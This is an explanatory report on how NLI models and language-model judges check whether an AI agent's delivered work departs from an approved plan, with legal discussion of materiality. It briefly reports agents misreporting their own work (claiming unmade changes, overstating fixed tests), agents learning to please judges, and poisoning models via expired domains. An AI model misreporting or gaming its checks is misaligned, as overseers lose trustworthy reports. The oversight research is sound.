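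Newer models also have trouble with reversed relationships. Bai and colleagues created errors by reversing the order of two events, or which one caused the other, without changing the events themselves. GPT-5 identified this type of error in 17% of cases and o3 in none. The task was harder than answering yes or no, because a model that noticed a problem but named the wrong type also failed. The researchers' own small models succeeded in more than 86% of cases, so training can help, although those models were trained on errors made in the same way.

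### Numbers, negation and exceptions

The hosting price tests whether a model can detect that 43 is more than 40. A harder case would be an invoice that lists $28 a month for the server and $15 for storage. Neither line contradicts a ceiling of $40, so a method that scores one pair at a time can miss the overrun. MiniCheck's poor result on CoverBench suggests that small checkers do badly at combining such facts even when given the whole document. A program that adds the two amounts and compares the total with a recorded limit is more reliable.

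When a statement rounds a figure from the document, such as 1000.3 to 1000, the right label depends on how much precision the context requires. Seo and colleagues classified about 10% of the ambiguous items they found as numerical problems of this kind.

According to *SesameBERT*, a model may also learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the premise contains a negative word that the hypothesis lacks. Such a model would label "The website does not store patient data outside the EU" a contradiction of a commitment to keep patient data inside the EU, although the sentence supports that commitment.

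Contracts often combine a negative with an exception, as in a clause that forbids disclosure to anyone "except its employees". Koreeda and Manning measured how such exceptions affect accuracy on whichever label, entailment or contradiction, is less common for each hypothesis. Accuracy was 77% without an exception and 40% when the exception appeared in the same sentence or list item. When the exception appeared elsewhere in the contract, accuracy fell from 72% to zero. The zero comes from few cases, but the same problem could arise in a plan that requires all patient data to stay in the EU and exempts backups two pages later.

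### Long documents

BERT can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and 86% of the contracts in ContractNLI were longer than that. Newer models accept far more text, but Laban and colleagues found that length also reduced accuracy. An NLI model trained on one standard dataset had a balanced accuracy of 56.4% when it compared whole articles with whole summaries, and 71.2% when it compared two article sentences with one summary sentence at a time. Splitting the text this way improved a model with additional training data only from 72.1% to 72.5%, so better training can provide much of the benefit of splitting.

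Splitting can also hide a departure. Suppose a description of the clinic's website states that it stores patient records in Frankfurt and, much later, that it copies them every night to a server in Virginia. The first statement strongly supports the commitment to EU storage. SummaC's simpler version keeps only the strongest support for each commitment, so it would count this commitment as met and ignore the second statement.

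HallDetect deals with this by looking separately for the strongest support and the strongest contradiction. It checks each claim against the whole document and then against the document divided into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, 31 passages in all. But each additional passage is another chance to find a contradiction that isn't there. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that their main difficulty was pronouns separated from the words they refer to, which produced false contradictions. For example, a passage that begins "It stores everything in the US" might be about the clinic's staff newsletter.

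### Disagreement over the labels

People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) analysed sentence pairs that were each labelled by 100 people. In one pair, the premise was "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis was that some of these offices are very unhelpful. 25 people chose entailment, 49 chose neutral and 26 chose contradiction.

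The collection contains only pairs that a smaller group had already disagreed about, so people should disagree less about ordinary sentences. But Choi also cites earlier research in which disagreement persisted as more people labelled the same pairs, which suggests that carelessness is not the only cause. Negation and words such as "most" and "only" explained just a few percent of the variation in disagreement, so removing them from a plan would probably do little to make people agree about it.

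Errors and ambiguities in the labels also affect comparisons between checkers. Seo and colleagues judged 9.1% of their 1,749 test items ambiguous and another 6.7% mislabelled. Two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 suspicious items examined by hand. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth in their ranking of models.

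The closest evidence on agents comes from *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026). Two people independently read 100 records of agents doing simulated household tasks and judged whether the actions followed the structure of the declared plan. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.42, 0.37 and 0.19 for the three models that had acted as agents, the last based on only 18 records. A rule-based program's kappa with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, so it agreed with them roughly as well as they agreed with each other.

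In one of the study's records, an agent opened a microwave three times while trying to heat a tomato. Reasonable people could disagree about whether detours like this break a plan. An NLI model trained on one person's answers would raise false alarms or miss departures for someone who reads plans differently.

### Artifacts that need a description

NLI compares texts, so a website, a booking or a changed database has to be described in sentences before a model can check it. *RunAgent* (2026), a system for carrying out plans written in ordinary language, uses a language model to summarize the output of each step, then checks the summary against a constraint. The model is instructed to include only the key factual results and not to infer facts that aren't in the output.

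These instructions are sensible for checking a known constraint, but they could lead the model to omit an addition from its summary. For example, it might leave out the clinic's tracker because the step was about building a booking page, and comparing the summary with the plan would then not reveal the tracker. A description written by the agent that did the work is even riskier, since agents sometimes claim to have made changes to a program that they never made.

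Splitting a text into separate statements also introduces errors. Song and colleagues examined a sample of false alarms from reviews of language-processing papers and traced 58% to the step in which the language model rewrote a comment as premises. The model had added to the reviewer's point, changed its direction or made it vaguer. A model that splits a plan could turn "about $40 a month" into "at most $40 a month" and create a departure that the clinic would never have noticed.

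HallDetect reduces this risk by telling its language model to copy claims word for word. That works for a written report or a brochure, but not for much of a website's behaviour, which isn't written down in sentences that the model could copy.

### No measure of importance

Even an NLI model that never made a mistake would leave the clinic with a problem. It would give these labels to four features of the delivered website, assuming the plan didn't mention button colours:

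| Feature | Label |
|---|---|
| Hosting costs $43, over a limit of $40 | Contradiction |
| Patient data is in the US instead of the EU | Contradiction |
| The booking button is green | Neutral |
| The website has a visitor tracker | Neutral |

The clinic would expect the agent to choose a button colour, but it might refuse the website because of the tracker. Each label covers both a feature that probably matters and one that probably doesn't.

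The model's probabilities measure confidence in the label, so they don't show whether a departure is material. A model can assign as high a probability to $43 exceeding $40 as to the US being outside the EU. Taking the mean or minimum of the scores doesn't help either, because both treat every commitment alike.

Checking for contradiction instead of support replaces one kind of error with another. When Song and colleagues checked reviews of natural-science papers, asking whether a paper contradicted a premise worked better than asking whether it supported the premise. AUROC rose from 63.3% to 67.5%, because the support question penalized details that the paper didn't mention. On the clinic's website, looking only for contradictions would prevent the false alarm about the green button, but it would also miss the tracker.

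Recording an acceptable range for the hosting price and a ban on trackers would change the labels for those two features, but someone at the clinic would have to think of both before approving the plan.

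## Checking with a language model as judge

An NLI model can label the clinic's tracker "neutral", but it cannot assess whether the tracker matters. A model judge is a language model prompted to assess whether a piece of work meets stated requirements. The prompt can contain almost any question, such as whether a typical clinic would object to a tracker. This flexibility is the main reason to use a judge, but a small change in the question can change the answer.

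### What a judge receives and returns

A judge can use only what someone puts in its prompt or lets it open. Five inputs would help it check the clinic's website.

| Input | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The clinic's original request | Shows whether the plan itself was wrong |
| The approved plan | Sets the commitments, such as hosting for at most $40 and storage in the EU |
| The website and its code | Reveals the tracker, which the plan doesn't mention |
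| The record of the agent's actions | Shows when the agent replaced library X, and perhaps why |
| A rubric, which is a list of criteria | Tells the judge which departures the clinic won't accept |

Many judges receive less than this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes one of its grading prompts in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The judge receives the task instructions, a single criterion and the submitted files. It must rely only on what the files contain, and it must fail the submission on that criterion if any required element is missing, materially wrong or unsupported. It returns a pass or a fail, with short reasons that cite the submission.

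This judge can't open the outside sources that a submission cites, so under its prompt it must not fail work for that reason alone. That is fair to the agent, but a specific, well-formed citation could pass even if the cited document doesn't support the claim.

Some judges return a score, and someone has to decide how low it must be to justify refusing the work. A judge's reasons are useful mainly when they point to evidence. If a judge reports that the hosting invoice shows $43, a person can confirm it in seconds. General reasons, such as "the website largely follows the plan", come from the same model as the verdict and may be wrong in the same way.

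### Ways to put the question

The simplest approach is to ask the model for one overall verdict on whether the website meets the approved plan. This takes little compute, but the model has to assess every commitment at once, and the clinic can't tell from a bare "no" which one failed.

With a rubric, the judge checks one criterion at a time. GDP.pdf, a test of how well models answer questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. An answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in a September ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model could get that result by meeting about 92% of them. False alarms add up, as they do with NLI. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of the criteria would reject about 12% of perfect answers.

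A rubric can also treat some criteria as more important than others. FrontierCode, a test of code changes, gives a submission zero if it fails any "blocking" check. The clinic could make EU storage a blocking criterion and have a high hosting price only lower the score, as long as it decided this before running the judge.

Even with a rubric, a judge's scores are approximate. RAND, a research organization, tested automated graders that score answers against rubrics and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best grader did at least as well as a small group of non-expert people and cost far less.

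A third approach is to show the judge two pieces of work and ask which is better. This suits qualities that are hard to define, such as how professional a report looks. But the better of two websites may still be unacceptable, and the clinic has only one website, so the judge would have nothing to compare it with.

Finally, a judge can run the artifact, for example by opening the website and trying to book an appointment. This can reveal defects that the text of a file doesn't show. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that tested AI models on professional work, found stray black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files, partly by converting them to images and looking at them, the squares disappeared. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%, so a model that looks at a defect doesn't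 always recognize it or fix it.

### Judging the goal, the plan and the actions

An agent can follow a bad plan perfectly, or achieve the user's goal while ignoring the plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges to tell these cases apart. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. One judge assesses whether the agent achieved the goal, another whether the plan was good, and a third whether the agent's actions followed the plan. Four more assess tool choice, tool use, logical consistency and efficiency. On the clinic's website, using library Y would fail the plan adherence check but might pass the goal check.

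The researchers tested the judges on 59 records of AI agents answering research questions, in which experts had marked 281 errors. A single general judge found 154 of them, or 54.8%. The specialized judges together found 267, or 95%. The difference was largest for minor errors, where the general judge found less than a third and the specialized judges found 81%. Describing the agent's design to the general judge barely helped, so splitting up the questions probably accounts for most of the gain.

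The 95% figure depends on how strictly one decides whether a judge has "found" an error. In the main test, people decided this, and by their count the judge for tool use found 96.9% of the errors in its area. When a language model decided instead, the figure was 78.6%.

The plan-adherence judge, which is closest to the clinic's problem, found 89% of the 65 errors in its area. When scores were grouped into three bands, its score matched a person's for 86% of the records. Agreement averaged 73% across six of the judges but was only 36% for the efficiency judge, which tended to deduct points for unrelated faults. The main results don't cover the goal judge, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's work, and Jia and colleagues list that judge among the parts that need refinement.

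A judge can also score the same record differently from one run to the next. The researchers ran each judge five times on the same records and measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. Alpha was 0.83 for plan adherence and 0.63 for plan quality. An automated search for better prompts raised alpha for plan quality to 0.81, largely because the new prompts had more detailed scoring criteria.

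This test provides little evidence about false alarms, meaning how often the plan-adherence judge would flag an agent that had followed its plan. Only 52% of the judge's flags counted as correct, but the paper's accuracy figures match a count over the 281 known errors alone. If the figures were calculated that way, the other 48% of flags were for real errors that the annotators had assigned to another judge's area.

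### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2025) measured false alarms in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*. They gave three models the descriptions of more than 700 small programming problems, each with a correct program, and asked whether the program met the requirement, so any answer of "no" was a false alarm.

They also varied the prompt. One version asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for corrected code if the verdict was no. The first three rows below show the results on one set of problems, HumanEval. The last two show prompts designed to reduce the false alarms.

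| Correct programs accepted (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52.4 | 59.1 | 78.0 |
| Verdict and explanation | 22.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| Verdict, explanation and correction | 11.0 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| List the obligations, then check each | 72.0 | 67.7 | 82.9 |
| Describe required and actual behaviour, then compare | 85.4 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected almost nine out of ten correct programs. Jin and Chen attribute this to "over-correction", in which a model that has to propose a fix tends to judge that something needs fixing. The effect was much weaker in the other two models and sometimes reversed. On another set of problems, asking for an explanation raised Claude's acceptance rate from 56.9% to 66.1%.

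The two improved prompts make the model work out what the program has to do before looking for faults. They didn't always help either. On that second set, listing the obligations lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 63.7% to 48.3%.

A larger problem with the remedies is that every program in the comparison was correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. The improved prompts may have helped the models understand the code or only made them more lenient. Finding out which requires running the same prompts on faulty programs.

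The three models are also old, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to how a current judge will perform. Before relying on a judge, a company can easily repeat the experiment by running the judge on past work that customers accepted and past work that they refused.

### When checking is harder than doing

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that language models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks, even though checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The gap appeared in multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

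One plausible explanation is that a model doing a task can choose a method it handles well, while a model checking the result has to follow someone else's method. A model that could build a booking calendar with one library may still misread a calendar that another agent built with a different library.

The models in this study were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, which seems to contradict the results for GPT-4o. The findings are compatible if a judge's bias toward harshness or leniency depends on the task and the prompt. In that case, a correction that assumes judges always err in the same direction won't work.

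The models also missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. A judge could therefore miss a flight booked for the wrong weekend, which an exact comparison of the dates would catch. Giving the models explicit criteria improved their accuracy, which supports using rubrics.

*When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) found that using a model to check solutions helped more with logic and mathematics than with questions that depend on recalling facts. A judge could probably add two hosting charges and notice that the total exceeds $40, but it might need to look up which country a hosting company's "region 4" is in.

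### What the agent hands over

A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence the agent provides. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave coding agents ten small tasks in a program built for the study. Some agents received an ordinary request, like one a colleague might write. Others received a "contract" that listed the goal, the files they could change, the tests to run and the evidence to return. In a few runs, the contract also included a fixed template for the report.

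The contracts didn't improve the work, because it was already correct. All 64 runs passed hidden checks, and none changed a file outside the permitted set. The tasks were too easy to show whether a contract prevents departures.

The contracts made the agents' work easier to review. Three model reviewers assessed every run without knowing which instructions the agent had received. Their average score for the evidence was 3.90 out of 5 with an ordinary request and 4.73 with a contract. The score was higher with a contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none. Only 7% of the agents with an ordinary request listed the files they had changed and why, compared with 93% of those with a contract. No agent in either group described the remaining risks, but all four agents that received the template did. The contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%.

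The higher score was to be expected, since the contracts asked for evidence and the reviewers then scored that evidence. The reports had also more than doubled in length, so the reviewers may have rewarded length as well as content. A more reliable, practical finding is that agents supply evidence when asked and usually don't otherwise.

Because all the work was correct, the experiment also gives a small measure of false alarms. The reviewers accepted the work without reservation in 86% of reviews when the agent had received an ordinary request, and in 93% when it had received a contract. That difference could be due to chance. In the remaining reviews, they mostly expressed mild doubts, and their combined verdict never required a repair.

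Some of those doubts were about extra work. Agents with contracts tended to write extra tests, and a few reviewers treated these as more than the task required, although the agents had stayed within the permitted files. Schmalbach suggests stating in the contract whether extra work is welcome.

In one run, the agent reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed. In another case, a reviewer blamed one agent for a flaw that belonged to a different task in the same batch, but the other two outvoted it. Using three reviewers helped when only one of them made a mistake. It would help less with mistakes that all three tend to make, and copies of one model may well share such tendencies.

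### The "reasonable client"

Tests can show whether a small programming task was done correctly, but not whether a logo or an architect's drawing was. The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, has people judge the results instead. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's and vote on whether it satisfies the client's brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

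The test resembles the reasonable-owner standard in the dispute over the factory's aluminium walls, but it is stricter, because real clients sometimes accept work that isn't as good as a professional's. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Evaluators can agree more easily when nearly all the work fails, as it did when the index began and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

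Agents have improved since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

An analysis of earlier failures found poor quality in 45.6% of them and incomplete work in 35.7%. It is easy to write a rubric criterion that catches a missing file, but much harder to write one that rejects an amateurish drawing and accepts a simple one.

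The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the evaluators with an AI agent that opened both deliverables in the relevant software and decided whether a client would accept the new one. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then used the judge on two newer models.

| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
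|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had refused at least about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge approved, and at least about 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. These estimates assume that the judge approved every project people had accepted, so the true shares are higher if it rejected any of them. Matching the human acceptance rate on old models didn't guarantee accurate decisions on new ones.

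In one project, a client asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the image should have shown was crude and malformed. To catch this, the judge had to open the 3D project and inspect it. The Center for AI Safety argues that current agents are still weak at operating professional software, so an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades.

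### Grading professional work by comparison

GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in each occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5.

To measure agreement, the researchers scored each decision as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is the expert's score and *A* is the automated grader's, their agreement is 1 − |*H* − *A*|. When one grader has a preference and the other calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5.

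The automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' advantage over chance. The experts' own rate may be the more important number, because it shows that two professionals often disagree about which of two reports is better, and no judge can match both when they do.

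The grader also had no internet access and could run only Python code. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't score them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, but that model succeeded on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference between GPT-5.5's two results probably comes from the kind of work, since the index includes a lot of animation, 3D design and audio. Project length is a less likely explanation, because agents' success on the index didn't fall as projects got longer.

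The tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*. A judge that does well with a complete brief may do worse with a plan like the clinic's, which names library X without explaining why.

### Order, length and familiar style

A judge that compares two pieces of work may favour one because of its position. The usual safeguard is to ask again with the order reversed and treat a changed answer as a tie. Position can also matter when a judge reads many items in a row, so Schmalbach shuffled the 64 runs differently for each reviewer. Shuffling spreads any such effect across the items but doesn't remove it from a single verdict.

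Length can mislead a judge because a long report may look thorough even when it contains little evidence. Some benchmarks now correct for this, such as HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which Artificial Analysis uses length-adjusted scores. People may be swayed by appearance too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that layout and visual design influenced the experts' judgments in GDPval, which would help explain why Claude did better on presentations and spreadsheets than on plain text.

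Other evidence also suggests that judges favour work like their own. GDPval's grader, built from an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts when assessing work by OpenAI's more capable models. Those comparisons were also harder for people, so bias may not explain the whole drop. *When Does Verification Pay Off* offers more direct evidence, finding that models tended to accept wrong solutions when these resembled ones they would have produced. It recommends a checker that "thinks differently" from the solver, and advises against using strong reasoning models to check their own work.

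Artificial Analysis uses panels of three language models as judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But for most of its checks on long office projects, only one judge decides each question. This balances the bias across a whole test but does little to protect any one piece of work from it. Someone who needs a reliable verdict on a single website should have all three judge it and look at where they disagree.

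In one experiment in *Contractual Skills*, Liu (2026) took the simpler precaution of never letting a model grade its own output. Judges' scores have another weakness, which is that a high average can hide outputs a person would have refused. In another experiment in the same paper, agents using ordinary instructions averaged 4.69 out of 5 for quality, although 8.3% of their outputs contained a critical error.

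Comparisons can be informative despite these biases. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings of AI models based on pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings based on known correct answers. The failed judge for the Remote Labor Index overstated the models' success by a factor of two or three, but its ranking of them had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. A company could use such a ranking to choose between two agents, but the clinic couldn't use it to determine whether one particular website is acceptable.

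### Claims that the work is done

An agent's report can mislead a judge more directly through its claims than through its style. If the report claims that all patient data is in the EU and the judge has no other evidence, the judge will probably accept the claim. The reviewers who noticed the false claim about four failing tests had other information about the program's tests.

The best remedy is to show the judge evidence that the agent didn't write. Liu tested agents with simulated business tools that blocked every high-risk action, such as sending a message to a customer, and recorded whether the agents then claimed to have taken the action. In such a test, the tool's log records what happened, so the judge only has to compare the claim with the log. For the clinic, the equivalent would be the hosting company's record of where the database is.

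Agents trained on a judge's scores can also learn to please the judge without doing what the user wanted.

### Compared with entailment

A judge has an advantage over an NLI model when a commitment depends on several parts of an artifact. To check that patients can book appointments, a judge can open the website, choose a time, submit the form and look for the booking in the calendar. An NLI model would need someone to describe these steps and their results first. A judge can also consider a requirement such as "suits our patients", which has no field to compare and no single sentence that would entail it.

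A judge can also distinguish between two features that an NLI model would label "neutral". Given the code and asked to list anything a clinic might not expect, it would probably mention the tracker and leave out the green button. But no recent test described here measures how reliably judges do this. The Agent GPA experiment measured whether judges could find errors, and the Remote Labor Index measured whether they could recognize professional quality. Neither measured whether judges could tell which departures a person would refuse after approving a plan.

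For short, explicit commitments, a judge adds expense and inconsistency for little benefit. A program can compare $43 with $40 and get the same answer every time, while a judge might pass the extra $3 in one run and fail it in the next.

Like an NLI model, a judge can't flag what its evidence leaves out, and it can't find a mistake in the approved plan unless it has the original request. Even a judge that inspects the website itself can miss data that the server copies to another country at night.

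Both methods have a subtler problem when the plan names library X but doesn't mention that the clinic chose it because its staff can maintain it. An NLI model will detect only that the libraries differ. A judge may give a sensible explanation that library Y has the same functions and that most clinics wouldn't mind the change. That explanation would be persuasive, but the judge would have missed a departure that matters to this clinic.

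## How consistently people and models apply the word "material"

A model judge that doesn't know why the clinic chose library X will probably approve library Y. One possible remedy is to put a legal test in the prompt, so that the judge must decide whether the departure is "material", but courts disagree about that word. The judges in the pipe case split four to three, and American courts take three approaches to clauses that limit liability.

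A legal test could make a judge more reliable in three ways. The judge might give the same answer more often when asked again, agree more often with other people, or be right more often about what a particular clinic would accept. Suppose a judge approves library Y in ten runs out of ten, and 80 out of 100 people would approve it too. The judge is consistent and agrees with most people, but it is wrong if the clinic's staff can maintain only library X.

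### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as "hosting costs no more than $40 a month", defines a violation in advance, so whoever applies it only has to establish the facts. With a standard, such as "no material increase in the cost of hosting", whoever applies it also has to decide what counts as a violation.

| What the agent delivers | "No more than $40 a month" | "No material increase in cost" |
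|---|---|---|
| $43 a month, when $40 was a rough guess | False alarm | Probably passes |
| $43 a month, when $40 was the exact amount of a grant | Correct flag | Missed departure, unless the checker knows about the grant |
| $40 a month plus a $600 setup fee | Missed departure | Probably a correct flag |

The rule gives wrong results when its wording doesn't fit its purpose. A checker using the standard can avoid these mistakes, but only if they know the purpose, and two careful checkers may still disagree.

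A rule takes effort to write before the work starts, while a standard takes fresh thought in every case. If it takes half an hour to work out a good price limit and three minutes to judge whether one price increase is material, the rule starts to save time after ten purchases.

Standards handle unforeseen situations better than rules do, but people can disagree about how to apply them. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that legal systems can limit this disagreement through means such as appeals and binding precedents. A model that applies a vague principle usually has neither.

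A model may also apply fixed rules when it is given a standard. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide which posts an online platform should remove. They argue that these models in effect create "rules by the millions", a network of tiny rules that escapes ordinary oversight. A model asked to judge whether price increases are "material" might likewise flag everything above 10%, although nobody chose that figure.

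### Which lies people think undo consent

Whether a departure needs fresh consent depends partly on what the person originally consented to. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) found that large majorities of American respondents thought people who agreed because of a lie had still consented, across more than two dozen scenarios about surgery, sex, police searches, contracts and other matters. Legal and philosophical writing usually treats consent obtained through a serious lie as invalid.

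People do think some lies undo consent. In one study, 152 participants rated how far a woman had consented to sex with a man who deceived her. The average was 79 out of 100 when he lied about being married, 46 when he lied about his HIV status, and 26 when he pretended to be her boyfriend, who was his twin brother. Participants disagreed a great deal about the last two lies. The standard deviation for each was about 39 points, compared with about 50 if half the participants had answered 0 and the other half 100.

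Sommers then tested whether people care more about what is essential to an act or about what matters to the person who agreed to it. In one scenario, a man buys something to earn reward points for a trip to Europe. He hardly cares what he buys, because he plans to give it to charity. The clerk lies either about which item he is ordering or about whether the purchase earns points.

The 604 participants in this study each read about a purchase, a medical examination or a tattoo. They recognized that the second kind of lie mattered more to the person, but they thought the first kind did more to undermine consent. In their view, a buyer who gets the wrong product has not consented to the purchase, but one who gets the right product without the points has.

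Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, later tried to identify the "essential" features without asking about consent. One test, based on whether people say that someone did one thing "by" doing another, predicted people's judgments of consent, but another test of how people describe actions did not. There may therefore be a stable pattern in what people consider essential.

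That pattern could mislead a judge of an agent's work. Most people would probably consider a working calendar essential to a booking website and the choice of library a detail. A judge that fully matched their views would approve a switch to library Y, even if a clinic had chosen library X for its staff. This is an extrapolation, because Sommers asked about lies and an agent may substitute a library without deceiving anyone.

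### How well people and models fill gaps in a contract

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, measured how well people can work out what the parties to a contract wanted. They hid one clause in each of three real contracts and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

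| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| 465 lay people | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six language models | 88% |
| The same models, given only the dispute and the contract's title | 68% |

The difference between lawyers and lay people could be due to chance. Legal experience seemed to make people less accurate in one of the disputes, where a tea company told its supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. Most of the lawyers who got this wrong thought the company had to pay only for bottles on a signed purchase order. That arrangement is sensible and probably usual, but the hidden clause also made the company pay for bottles produced from a forecast.

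The models relied heavily on what is usual too, which is why they did fairly well without seeing the contract. Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 recent contracts. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed normal practice or the legal default, and 59.8% when it didn't. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so these two figures are approximate.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and they all chose the same wrong answer on two of them. In the bottle dispute, models correctly answered in 84 runs that the tea company had to pay, and then had to say what price the supplier could charge. None of the 84 answers about price was right, but 81 were identical, so this would rank among the models' best results if only agreement were measured.

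These findings are encouraging for commitments that carry their usual meaning, but less so for the clinic, whose reason for wanting library X is unusual and appears nowhere in the plan. Also, Arbel and Hoffman asked what the parties had agreed to, not whether a breach was material, so their figures for lawyers are only an indirect baseline for judgments of materiality.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models aren't yet fit to interpret contracts and statutes for judges. They say no experiment can show a model's interpretation is correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". An experiment can answer this objection for one kind of question by hiding a clause that the parties really wrote. The objection applies less to an agent's work, because the clinic can usually say whether it would accept library Y.

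### Models in the role of judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. (Eric Posner is a law professor, not the judge who decided the sausage casings dispute.) The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

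Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model, while sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked. A model's agreement with people can therefore depend on which people it is compared with.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which human judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the law consistently and without errors. The judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law when it was a rule than when it was a standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

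Posner suggested that the models' consistency might also be a weakness, since law students apply the law just as rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Rigidity does little harm when a plan sets a true condition, such as EU storage, but it does more under the doctrine of substantial performance, which requires a court to consider the builder's good faith and how much the builder would lose.

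Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this kind of balancing. They compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In each case, following the legal rule could conflict with reaching a just result. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when they were told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when they were told to do justice.

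Requiring the models to give reasons or showing them precedents had little effect. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may be better at balancing competing factors. Still, the results suggest that models may have trouble applying section 241, which requires a court to weigh five factors against one another.

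Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentences, with every model coming closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The study uses the average as its benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. But anyone who gives typical answers will be closer to the average than people who disagree with one another, even if the typical answer is wrong.

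### The same question in different words

A model can answer one prompt the same way every time and still change its answer when someone rephrases the question. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that a change in a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion about what a legal text meant. The models' answers also differed from people's.

Arbel and Hoffman checked for a simple version of this problem in 145 contracts. They asked models in one session whether the first party should win the dispute, and in another whether the second party should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time.

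A judge could contradict itself in the same way about an agent's work. "Is this departure material?" and "Would a reasonable client accept this departure?" are nearly opposite questions, so a reliable judge should answer yes to one and no to the other. Asking only the first question, even ten times, would not reveal a contradiction with the second. Asking both takes little extra work, and a person can review the case if the answers conflict.

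A model's training data can also distort its answers. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports a speaker's warning, based on a paper by Google researchers, that someone could plant a false fact in a model by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains, or by editing Wikipedia entries. Rewording the question would probably not expose the error, because the model could repeat it each time.

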